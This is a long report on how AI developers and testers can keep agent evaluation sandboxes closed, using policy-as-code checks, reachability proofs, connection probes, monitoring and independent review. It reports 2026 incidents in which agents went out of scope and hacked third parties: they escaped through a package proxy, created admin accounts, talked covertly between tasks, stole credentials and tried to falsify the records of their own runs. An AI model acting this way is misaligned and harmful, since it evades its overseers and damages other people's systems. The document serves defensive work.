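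Old test environments should be easier to replace than old storage. Some files in the open buckets that El Yadmani and colleagues sampled date from 2008, and an owner may not know which program still depends on them. Test machines usually last hours or days, and engineers build new ones from stored templates. A safer template could therefore reach nearly every run within weeks, unless people keep copying an old scenario with its original network settings.

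A closed default would help less with the other ways that agents got out. AISI opened its network on purpose, much as an owner removes the block on a bucket that has to be public. It had already made the explicit decision that a closed default would require, and its mistake was to keep relying on that decision as the models improved. OpenAI's proxy, like Capital One's firewall, was a permitted route with too much access, and the remedy for that kind of fault is to narrow what the permitted service can reach.

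El Yadmani and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many misconfigured storage buckets exist, but an AI developer can list its own test environments and count the open paths before and after it changes a default. If a few developers did this for a year, they would produce better evidence about secure defaults than the storage studies have so far.

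## What policy as code can and cannot catch

Engineers create and delete test machines all the time, so counting the open paths in every test environment by hand would be slow. With *policy as code*, engineers write down which settings they permit, and a program checks each environment against those rules before anyone uses it. Unlike a staged rollout, this check doesn't depend on something visibly breaking. According to *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* (Bjørner and Jayaraman, 2015), a wrong network setting in Microsoft's cloud may go unnoticed until someone attacks the network or a correctly configured device goes offline.

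### From a file to a running network

The method depends on *infrastructure as code*, which means that engineers describe their machines, networks and permissions in text files instead of setting them by hand on a provider's website. A change then goes through these steps:

1. An engineer edits the files.
2. A deployment tool works out what it would have to create, alter or delete, and writes this down as a plan.
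3. A rule engine reads the plan and rejects it if it breaks a rule.
4. If the plan passes, the tool carries it out.
5. From then on, another program regularly compares the running system with the files and reports any differences.

The last step is necessary because people also change running systems directly, for example while fixing an outage, and the files don't record those changes. Engineers call the resulting mismatch between the files and the running system *configuration drift*.

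The best-known rule engine is Open Policy Agent (OPA), which *ARPaCCino* (2025), a paper on using language models for such checks, calls the de facto standard. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), OPA takes structured data from any system that queries it, applies rules written in a language called Rego, and returns a decision. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (2026), a rule finds the AWS virtual machines in a plan and rejects any that lack a label for their environment.

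Cedar is a language from AWS for writing permission policies. Each policy states who may or may not take which action on which resource, and under what conditions. Its designers used a proof assistant to prove important properties of the language, according to *Cedar* (2024). But *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error during a decision. If the ignored policy forbade an action, a broader policy may then permit that action. Cedar has a validator that helps writers avoid such mistakes. Still, a rule can fail as silently as the settings it covers, so somebody should test it with a change it ought to reject.

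Rejecting a change also has little effect if people can easily override the rejection. Sentinel, a rival tool that *ARPaCCino* describes, has three enforcement levels. An advisory rule only warns, a soft-mandatory rule lets an authorised person override it, and a hard-mandatory rule blocks the change. The strictest level seems right for a sandbox's outer boundary, because an organisation that skips a known check under pressure would probably override one too.

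### Patterns and proofs

The simplest rules check the configuration text for a pattern. A rule might require every sandbox's firewall to include a line that denies all outgoing traffic. A firewall would still pass if a setup line allowing all traffic had been left above that one by mistake, which would leave the sandbox open.

A proof deals with the traffic itself. A program translates the whole list of firewall lines, including their order, into a logical formula that is true for exactly those packets (small units of network traffic) that the firewall lets through. It then checks whether this statement holds for every packet that could leave the sandbox:

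the firewall allows the packet ⇒ the packet's destination is permitted

A program called a solver either proves the statement or finds a packet that breaks it. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, represents a packet by two 32-bit addresses, two 16-bit port numbers and an 8-bit protocol number. That makes 2¹⁰⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10³¹. This is too many to try one by one, so the solver reasons about whole ranges at once.

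Amazon's Zelkova applies the same idea to permissions. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues report that some AWS customers had written their own checks for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that makes files public. These checks can go wrong because they don't fully account for what a policy means as a whole.

The Zelkova paper uses the example of a folder of files for a university course. One policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. A second policy lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. The second policy lets any stranger read the answers, even though it looks careful. Zelkova can prove that the second policy allows everything the first one does. The first doesn't allow everything the second does, because it would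 deny the stranger's request to read the answers.

Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answers 99 percent of questions about real policies in less than 160 milliseconds, although such questions can be extremely hard in theory. AWS uses it many millions of times a day. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that Amazon calls one solver, which it uses for this and several other purposes, about a billion times a day. At these speeds, even a tester with two or three days for a whole round of tests could run a proof before each test.

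### Every route to the internet

Traffic from a test machine may pass through several firewalls, routing tables and gateways, each with its own settings. *Reachability analysis* combines these settings to determine whether the machine can reach the internet by any route.

Amazon's Tiros does this by building a model of the network. The model combines a general description of how AWS's network components behave, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules, with a snapshot of one customer's machines and settings. Tiros passes the model and a question to a solver, without sending any packets. It can also follow indirect routes. For example, machine A can tunnel to machine B if A can log in to B directly, or if A can tunnel to a machine C that can tunnel to B.

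Backes and colleagues ran Tiros on 10,000 randomly chosen snapshots of customers' networks. The faster of two solvers took a median of 1.4 seconds and at most 2.6 seconds. On artificial networks it could usually handle 100,000 machines, although one design with a vast number of separate paths took almost an hour with 10,000 machines. They don't report how many mistakes Tiros found, so these results show that the analysis is practical but not how many failures it prevents.

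Most of the examples concern outsiders getting in, whereas a sandbox has to stop an agent from getting out. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, an AWS customer, uses Tiros for something closer to that. Before deploying a new network, Bridgewater proves that the design contains no path an attacker could use to take data out.

AWS also sells a tool called Reachability Analyzer, which uses the Tiros model, as *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* confirms. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* lists its limits, and several of them matter for sandboxes:

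- It covers only IPv4, the older system of internet addresses. A sandbox that is closed on IPv4 but open on the newer IPv6 could look sealed.
- It doesn't support firewall rules that list domain names, which is how a tester might well permit the model's interface and nothing else.
- The two ends of a path can be in different accounts only if both belong to the same organisation, so a customer couldn't use it to look inside an outside partner's network.
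- It works from settings, so it can't reveal a device that behaves differently from its settings.

The last limit applies to this whole family of tools, and only a live probe can fill the gap.

Batfish also analyses paths from configuration files, including in networks that join a company's own equipment to a public cloud. Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows how to use it to check where traffic flows and whether the network meets its security policies. Backes and colleagues describe Batfish's published results as covering small but complex networks with a few dozen routers. That is tiny for a cloud provider but probably enough for many test environments.

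### Errors found at Microsoft

The most useful figures on errors come from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has used a tool called SecGuru since 2013. SecGuru checks firewall and router rules against *contracts*, statements of what the network must or must not allow. One contract requires that customers' machines can't reach the remote login ports of the devices that manage the data centre.

Bjørner and Jayaraman report that SecGuru ran after every router update and also once a day, for a total of more than 40,000 checks a month. Each check took well under a second. While Microsoft was building out its data centres, the tool raised about one alert a day, and a typical alert covered some 16,000 wrong addresses. If the check and alert figures describe the same period, roughly one check in 1,300 raised an alert. They add that engineers could act on every alert, unlike the output of many tools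 that search program code for bugs.

Engineers working to a carefully planned design still made a mistake like this about once a day, which fits the complexity view. But a known check that takes little effort caught the mistakes, which supports the practices view. The figures come from the people who built the tool, and they can't show how many errors it missed.

Microsoft later added a second tool, RCDC, to check the tables that routers use to forward traffic. Microsoft's *Network Verification* says that RCDC makes more than five billion solver queries a day across all the company's data centres. It can work at this scale because it checks each router separately and never has to assemble a picture of the entire network. *Validating datacenters at scale* (2019) explains that each router is checked against what its place in the design requires. If every router meets its requirements, the network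 as a whole behaves as intended.

An AI developer could copy this approach quite easily. Every sandbox of a given type is meant to run an agent and connect to the same one or two approved places, so a single contract could cover thousands of sandboxes, as long as engineers build them all from a common template.

Azure's engineers also use SecGuru to deal with drift. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2014) describes how it compares two sets of rules by the traffic they allow. Files that look completely different can allow the same traffic, while changing one character can greatly alter what is allowed. Engineers can use the comparison to confirm that nothing needed will stop working before they delete an old rule. Microsoft cut one old set from roughly 3,000 rules to 1,000 without causing an outage. This could counter the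 tendency of network settings to get looser over the years, because people would have less reason to leave an old opening in place just in case.

Microsoft says its checks find mistakes in settings, software bugs, faulty hardware, and errors that engineers introduced while troubleshooting an incident. Rules that only examine a plan before deployment would miss at least the faulty hardware and the troubleshooting errors.

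### A package proxy that passes the check

Suppose that a sandbox should have no access to the internet except for the model's interface, the server through which the agent's software reaches the model. The tester's first rule might look like this:

```
for each planned firewall line that allows traffic from the sandbox:
    if the line covers any public internet address
       other than the model's interface:
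        reject the plan
```

An engineer who needs to install some software proposes a change:

```
allow  sandbox -> anywhere    # temporary, for setup
```

"Anywhere" covers public addresses, so the rule engine rejects the plan. The engineer then asks for something more modest:

```
allow  sandbox -> package proxy
```

The proxy has an internal address, so this plan passes. But months earlier, another team gave the proxy a firewall line of its own:

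```
allow  package proxy -> anywhere
```

The rule covers only connections that start at the sandbox, so it never applies to the proxy's connection to the internet. Only the proxy, which fetches things on request, now separates the sandbox from the internet. An agent may need a flaw in the proxy to fetch anything other than packages, but OpenAI's agents found more than one.

A proof about packets might not reveal the problem either. The proxy ends the agent's connection and opens a new one in its own name, so no packet travels all the way from the sandbox to the internet. To find the route, the analysis has to treat the proxy as a relay, in the same way that Tiros handles a chain of remote logins:

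```
A can get to B if A may connect to B
A can get to B if A may connect to C, and C can get to B

reject the plan if the sandbox can get to any public address
    other than the model's interface
```

This version rejects the plan with the proxy, but it is very strict because it treats every machine as a possible relay. If the server behind the model's interface can open connections to the internet, the rule will reject every sandbox that uses that server. The testers will then have to add exceptions, judging each time that an agent can't make the service relay its traffic.

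OpenAI in effect made that judgement about its package proxy, and was wrong. A strict rule would not have corrected the judgement, but somebody would have had to write it down and sign it. Security staff could also have used the list of exceptions to see which few services they most needed to harden or disconnect.

### How far the checks would have helped in 2026

These checks would have been most likely to catch the open connection in Irregular's environments, where it was direct and nobody wanted it. But someone would have had to run them on Irregular's network, because the setting was not in Anthropic's files. The checks would also have needed the right rule. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and if Irregular thought the connection was permitted, a rule it wrote might have permitted it too.

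It would be safer if the customer wrote the rule and the supplier ran it and returned the result with each environment. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access. A program could check that statement if it were written as a rule.

An ordinary rule against internet access wouldn't have helped in AISI's July tests, because AISI had opened the network on purpose and would have written an exception. A rule like the one about labels might have helped a little more, by rejecting any sandbox with internet access unless a label named the approver, the models covered and the expiry date. A test with a newer model then couldn't run until someone renewed the approval. This wouldn't ensure that the renewal was wise, but it would prompt someone to revisit the decision, which AISI said it had failed to do soon enough.

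The checks would have helped with some of the faults in OpenAI's case. One was the shared credential that let agents store files on the proxy. Backes and colleagues say Zelkova can answer questions about AWS policies, including "Can an arbitrary user write to this resource?" Asking a similar question about the proxy would have exposed the permission.

Before a policy could have restricted writing, somebody would have had to think that writing mattered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a typical access policy of this kind covers the user, the device and the resource, but has no field for the action. Under such a policy, OpenAI's agents would have counted as authorised users of the proxy.

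No check on settings could have found the unknown flaws in the proxy's software. But the strict relay rule could have rejected the layout that made those flaws so useful, because applying the rule doesn't require knowing how an agent would get through.

Comparing the running proxy with its recorded configuration might have helped more than any check before deployment, because the agents changed the configuration themselves. According to OpenAI's timeline, they created two administrator accounts on the evening of 26 June and downloaded a plug-in to the proxy a few hours later. Responders found an unauthorised account and plug-ins on 5 July. If OpenAI had kept a list of permitted accounts and plug-ins, a daily comparison would probably have revealed the extra ones by 27 June. On-call staff decided that day that the run could continue, and seeing an unrecognised administrator account might have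 changed their minds. The comparison would have had to run on a separate machine, since the agents controlled the proxy.

On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. (A load balancer accepts incoming traffic and distributes it among internal machines.) The agents didn't need to edit an engineer's file first, so a check on the files would probably have missed this. OpenAI has since added controls that prevent the creation of such load balancers in that environment. It also plans to stop test workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The best place to apply a rule is a layer that the agent can't alter even with an administrator's password, and this matters more as agents become more capable.

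A rule could also have caught the later setup error at AISI, in which agents started a test with more access than the institute intended. But the institute would have needed to write down the intended access in enough detail for a program to compare it with the agents' actual access.

### Rules that nobody thought to write

One objection to policy as code is that a rule covers only what its writers thought of. If they had foreseen the open path, they might well have closed it without a rule.

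This is less of a problem for rules about results than for rules about causes. A ban on lines containing "anywhere" catches one kind of mistake, while a rule that no sandbox may reach a public address also catches a misordered list, a mistyped address range and a forgotten second network, even if nobody anticipated them. Microsoft similarly argues that drift has too many sources for any one tool to control, but that a check on the network's actual state can catch it whatever the cause.

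OpenAI warns that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A reviewer who sees one change at a time can easily approve them all. A reachability check tests the combined result after each change, so it would reject the change that completed the path.

Testers can also ask for a list instead of a yes or no. In tests on artificial networks, Backes and colleagues had Tiros list every open path from the internet to any machine. The same query in the other direction would list every modelled way out of a sandbox, including ones nobody had thought to forbid. The list could be overwhelming for a large company's network, but a sandbox's should have only one or two entries, so a person would quickly notice an extra one.

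The objection is harder to answer when the analysis leaves out a whole kind of route. Even a perfect map of routes to the internet would not have shown the message boards on OpenAI's package proxy. Testers can now write a rule that forbids several sandboxes from writing to the same storage, but most will write it because they have read about OpenAI's agents.

*ARPaCCino* suggests that language models could help write rules, partly because policy languages are hard to learn. This would probably reduce syntax errors. It would help less with rules that nobody had thought to write, unless testers also had a model look for ways around the rules it had written. Even then, the model would be working from a description of the environment, while an agent under test works on the environment itself.

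## Testing the environment before and during each run

A configuration test runs a system in the environment itself, as an agent would, with the settings the system will actually use. Because it observes the result, it can reveal mistakes that no rule covers. *Configuration Testing* (2019) describes such tests for single components, groups of components and whole systems. The simplest one for a sandbox is a connection test.

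### Existing tests with real settings

Mature programs come with thousands of tests, but these often assume default or invented settings. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) altered such tests to read the settings engineers were about to deploy. Some tests make sense only with one particular value, so the researchers tried several valid values for each setting and stopped using a test for that setting if it wrongly failed on any of them. They produced 7,974 configuration tests for five systems, mostly automatically.

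In one example, someone changed a setting in the HBase database to 2, although only values from 0 to 1 make sense. HBase accepted the value and ran more slowly. The configuration test failed, revealing the error, because HBase's work schedule didn't match the expected one.

The researchers reproduced 64 failures that users had reported, 51 caused by wrong settings and 13 by valid settings that exposed a bug. Their tests caught 62, 11 of them only after small manual edits to the tests. The two they missed involved code that no existing test ran. The startup checker that Xu and colleagues built would have caught at most 41.

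The tests did worse on errors that the researchers planted deliberately (fault injection), missing 300 of 1,055, or 28 percent. About a quarter of the missed errors had no visible effect because the program corrected or hid them. Most of the others had effects that no test triggered. In 42 cases a test triggered the effect but had no check that would flag it as wrong.

An open path out of a sandbox would often belong with those 42, because it doesn't stop anything from working. A test can detect the path only if someone has written it to expect a connection to fail.

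*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes a method closer to what a sandbox needs. It runs the production program with its real settings and data, isolated from live users, and alerts administrators when a change would alter who can do what. Administrators can run it before a change or periodically. The test requests can come from access logs or from a list they write. People testing AI agents would need the written list, because a sandbox's logs contain no escape attempts until an agent has made one.

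Where a test runs also affects its result. Sun and colleagues tested 92 configuration files from published containers and found 85 wrong values. But 76 were correct in the original container and failed only because the researchers' server lacked certain files and addresses or ran a newer version of the program. The researchers report no false alarms, which is fair if the aim is to catch such mismatches. For a sandbox, the reverse error is more worrying, where a probe run on a clean copy may miss an open path in the real sandbox.

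### Staged rollout at Facebook

In *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), Tang and colleagues report that Facebook engineers updated the site's settings thousands of times a day. Sun and colleagues cite a figure that configuration changes caused 16 percent of Facebook's service incidents. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how companies respond to incidents, concludes that configuration changes are as risky as code changes but that companies often test them less carefully.

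@Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a conference post by a Meta engineer, explains how Meta tests configuration changes. Its main configuration system can update more than a million servers within seconds. At first, careful engineers applied a change to one server out of, say, 12 and compared its performance with the others'. Meta then automated this by giving each service a test plan that states which machines should try the change, how long to wait, and which measurements count as healthy. If any plan's test fails, the system blocks the change.

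Meta says that configuration changes triggered a smaller proportion of its large incidents after it doubled the coverage of these tests. It made other safety improvements around the same time, so the tests may explain only part of the drop.

An AI tester could similarly start a new environment with a few closely supervised runs before beginning hundreds more. How much this helps depends on how often the agents misbehave. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs. If the runs had been independent, five supervised runs would have had about a 69 percent chance of revealing the problem, and ten about a 90 percent chance. They were not fully independent, so the real chances were probably lower. At Irregular's rate of one in 10,000, ten supervised runs would have only a 0.1 percent chance. A connection test is much better in such cases because it doesn't depend on an agent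 trying the path.

### A procedure for agent tests

For a hacking test that should have no internet access, testers could do the following before each run:

1. Probe every outbound route from inside the finished sandbox, using the agent's own credentials. The probe should try direct connections, name lookups, both kinds of internet address, every shared service and the neighbouring sandboxes. It should aim at a server that the testers own, so that it bothers nobody and they can see what arrives.
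2. Run the same probe in a copy of the sandbox where an engineer has opened a path on purpose. If it reports nothing, the probe is broken.
3. Look up every invented company, domain and software package on the public internet.
4. Solve the task by the intended route, starting with the access that the agent will have.
5. Write the scope into the prompt as instructions.
6. Block the run if a probe gets out or a check can't finish.

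The name check finds only names that somebody has registered, like the one that matched Irregular's invented company. It would miss the package name in the PyPI incident, which caused trouble because nobody had registered it. Testers could avoid both problems by registering the domains they invent and hosting fictional packages on a server inside the sandbox. They could also use domain endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, though an agent might then guess that the company is invented.

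The solvability check should come after the network is closed, because closing the network can make a task impossible. On 8 May, during training at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access and couldn't open the files. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package proxy, failed, and accidentally discovered that it could store a file there. Anyone who had tried the task under the same restrictions would have noticed that the files couldn't be opened.

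Scope instructions are useful even when the network settings are wrong. Anthropic recommends the instruction "You should not access the internet" over the statement "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and gives the agent a reason to think that the websites it sees are simulated. Anthropic's replays showed that instructions become less effective over a long run, so the harness should probably repeat them.

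### Which incidents the checks would have caught

| Check | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple connection probe | The open network behind all five incidents in Irregular's environments | The flaws in OpenAI's proxy; AISI's network, which was open on purpose |
| Lookup of invented names | The real domain that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked | The malicious package and the scan of 9,000 addresses |
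| Solving the task first | AISI's misconfigured prompts; OpenAI's training tasks with missing files | The target that Opus 4.6 cut off during its own run |
| Scope as instructions | No fault, but most of the attacks from Irregular's environments would have been less likely | AISI's agents, which already had a list of excluded systems |
| Blocking the run when a check fails | The same faults as the checks it enforces | Anything that starts after the run begins |

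Some checks have to cover more than the start of a run. The target machine for Anthropic's internal research model had a time limit that would shut it down after 24 hours. Comparing that limit with the length of the run would have revealed the problem, but solving the task in an hour would not have.

Solving the task also doesn't show whether an agent has too much access, because a solution works just as well with extra permissions. The agent had too much access in AISI's later test on its hardest simulated network. To detect this, the probe would also have to list everything the agent can reach inside the simulation, so that someone can compare the list with the design.

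### What testers changed in 2026

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. On 31 August it published practices for every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards, and outside testing has resumed under them. Before every evaluation, testers must verify that the sandbox is isolated and confirm that the task is solvable in principle. During the run, a live monitor must be given the test's scope and end any run that violates it. The model's API keys must stay outside the sandbox.

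The most demanding practice is to have the model under test attack its own sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the model closely while it does this, and it has no internet access and ideally runs inside a second sandbox.

A supervised rehearsal, in which the same models try to get out, could find flaws that a simple probe can't. Agents got out through OpenAI's rebuilt proxy within a day of the restart, so a rehearsal might well have found the flaw first. But OpenAI was running a very large number of agents, and a rehearsal with only a few would have had fewer chances to find it. A rehearsal also relies on the model to try hard and report honestly. Testers can check the model's report by watching the outer sandbox for connections.

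OpenAI's plan for its research systems includes two separate layers of network control around high-risk runs, and regular automated tests in which its own models look for weaknesses. It is adding automated probers that check whether controls still work, and decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. It is also building a tool that can stop evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. That rule would have required responders to stop the run of 27 June, because they knew the alert was real.

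OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments and a large exercise in which the company's strongest models attacked the environments' boundaries. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between supposedly isolated tasks. These failures fit the complexity view, because OpenAI had been strengthening the systems since the summer. They are also a good argument for such exercises, because OpenAI found the openings by deliberately testing for them.

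AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests too. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had made the three changes it promised: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. AISI had help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing. The setup error it disclosed in December probably happened after these changes.

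Governments have begun to write guidance as well. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including validating monitors and verifying containment before agents resume work. The containment practice addresses OpenAI's restart in July almost exactly. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute will work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but doesn't seek to make them compulsory. Irregular promised an open white paper on safe testing and internet access, but had apparently not published it by early December.

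### How many open paths remain

A small calculation shows how much a good check can achieve. Suppose that an organisation builds 200 test environments a year and leaves 2 percent of them open by mistake. That makes four open environments. If a check before the first run catches 95 percent of these, the expected number left is:

200 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.2 a year

This is one open environment every five years. Ten organisations of the same size would still have two a year between them.

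A second check that also catches 95 percent would reduce the figure to 0.01 a year, or one a century, but only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. If the first check misses 5 percent because those environments are not on the organisation's list of sandboxes, a second check that uses the same list will miss them too, and the figure will not fall.

| Checks | Open environments left per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
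|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% |
| One that catches 95% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Two that catch 95% each and fail independently | 0.01 | 1% |
| Two that rely on the same wrong list | 0.2 | 18% |
| One that catches 72%, as with the planted errors of Sun and colleagues | 1.1 | 68% |

All the inputs are guesses except the 72 percent, which comes from a different kind of system. The calculation also leaves out flaws like those in OpenAI's proxy.

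Testers can work from a wrong list, as Anthropic's incomplete first search showed. Meta had a similar problem with its staged tests. It originally asked each service's owners to list the settings that could affect the service, but the lists became inaccurate as the services changed. Meta now records which settings each server reads. An AI tester could likewise compare its list of sandboxes with the machines its cloud provider bills it for, or with the addresses in its network logs.

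### Realism, speed and false alarms

Closing the network makes some tests less realistic. Testers can reduce this problem by putting tools and documentation inside the sandbox beforehand, although they can't predict everything an attacker would look up. Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet if it and the outside tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. This condition seems reasonable, but it requires a much better monitor than a closed sandbox does.

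The checks vary widely in speed. A connection probe takes seconds. Sun and colleagues' configuration tests took less than ten minutes per file for three of the systems and tens of minutes for the other two. Solving a long hacking task, or letting a model attack the sandbox for a day, would take up much of Irregular's usual two or three days. Testers could do this slower work once for each template, well before a deadline, and repeat it when the template or the model changes.

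False alarms multiply as testers add checks. If every check must pass, and the checks err independently, the chance that a safe run gets through is the product of their individual pass rates:

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

In @Scale's hypothetical example, a safe change has an 86 percent chance of passing three tests. After engineers add three more, the chance falls to 23 percent. One unreliable test causes most of the drop, and removing it raises the chance to 76 percent. Meta finds such tests by running them on a setting that no program reads, which can't break anything, so any alarm must be false. Skipping the unreliable tests reduced the failure rate of individual test runs by more than a factor of three, but Meta has since had one large incident that a skipped test might have caught.

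People who see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. For a sandbox, it would be better to hold the run and repair an unreliable check than to skip it, because a single open path can be enough for an agent to do harm. Repairs should be manageable for connection probes, since testers only need to see whether a connection reaches their own server.

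### Monitoring as the last test

A live monitor tests the configuration again, this time with the actual agent. It can catch a path that opens after the run starts or that the earlier probes missed. A simple alarm on unexpected connections is enough for this.

OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. A connection alarm could have alerted them about three days before agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems. The first public site the agents reached through the rebuilt proxy was a bug tracker, which a service for fetching software packages had no obvious reason to contact.

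Testers also need to check the alarm. They can occasionally make a harmless but forbidden connection and see whether anyone responds, much as they would test the probe by deliberately opening a path.

The controls for stopping a run should be tested too, because people rarely use them until something has gone wrong. Xu and colleagues found that between 14 and 93 percent of settings critical to reliability and recovery, depending on the program, had no dedicated check at startup. The broken abort command that Opus 4.6 tried to use was a fault of this kind. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, the Australian government tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and use credentials they can revoke quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. A tester could try the abort command and the operator's stop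 button during the solvability check, when a failure would waste only a few minutes.

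## Independent review of test environments

Testers would run nearly all of those checks on their own environments. But a team that is sure a connection is closed has little reason to test it, and Anthropic and Irregular were both sure. An outsider is less likely to share that belief, so independent review is an obvious remedy.

People use "independent review" for three activities. In an *inspection*, an outsider examines an environment before agents run in it. In an *audit*, an outsider checks an organisation at regular intervals, usually to see whether it follows its own rules. An *investigation* begins after something has gone wrong. An inspection has the best chance of catching a forgotten firewall rule in time, but most outside review in 2026 was investigation.

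The closest thing to an inspection was probably the help AISI got from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre before resuming most of its testing. AISI describes this help as support, not as a test it had to pass, and both bodies are part of the British government.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed of the year. On 29 July, the two groups agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the models did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

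METR's visit to OpenAI was planned for two days but grew to six because OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it more data. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it received 1,196, selected because the agent had used the main message board. METR writes that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding, so a report based on the planned two days would have been much weaker.

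The investigators found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own runs. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent made one command look like another. These were small experiments, and METR found no sign that agents had used the technique on a larger scale. But transcripts are usually a reviewer's main evidence, so reviewers of such tests will also need records that the agents can't reach, such as network logs on a separate machine.

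Agents could post on the main message board with only the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, because the package proxy software was apparently not designed to keep its users apart. Removing the agents' broader permission to store files would therefore not have closed this channel. Someone reviewing the settings would have had to ask whether agents meant to be isolated should share a proxy at all.

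OpenAI asked METR to add a seventh question, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. METR thinks it did, and cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs can't be broken into by the intended route.

None of the seven questions covered OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says OpenAI's own report lacks self-reflection, especially about decisions and safety culture, and considers METR's report far more revealing. That seems fair about the agents, but the terms of METR's review also kept it from examining the decisions. Outsiders still have only OpenAI's account of why on-call staff let the run of 27 June continue and why the rebuilt proxy kept its internet connection.

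Some critics say that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and can decide whether to invite the investigators again. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It reports that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. A less direct pressure was more worrying. The investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing this, but any review that depends on an invitation will have the same problem.

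There was also too much material for METR to read itself, so it had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied. OpenAI had locked away the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved, so METR had no access to it.

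A review of network settings would be much easier, because a person can read the result of a connection probe in a minute without a model's help.

### Reviews of Anthropic and AISI

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for the investigators, before METR had reported anything. The first eight weeks would have ended by late November, but METR had apparently not published its findings by early December.

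In August AISI also said that it intended to have METR review its incident and that the two were still working out the scope. No such review seems to have appeared either, but AISI and Anthropic each published their own analysis on 23 October. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

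Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls AISI's work an "independent report". It was independent of Anthropic, but AISI itself had opened the network. Both analyses are mainly about the model. In a post on its investigation, AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave, but it refers readers to its own earlier update for its work on security.

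Outsiders have therefore mostly examined the agents and left the testers to describe their own practices. The future investigations METR wants would also focus on the agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants to search training data for similar behaviour, and ideally to see how a model behaves when developers leave out parts of that data. This could help explain why an agent went out of bounds, but it wouldn't help anyone find an open path.

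After an incident involving OpenAI affected Services Australia, a government agency, the Australian government chose to review how it had coped. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, judges both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines. It also concludes that the government's procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks, were poorly suited to this kind of incident. The review focuses on disclosure and preparedness and contains little about how to keep a sandbox closed.

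### Outsiders with regular access

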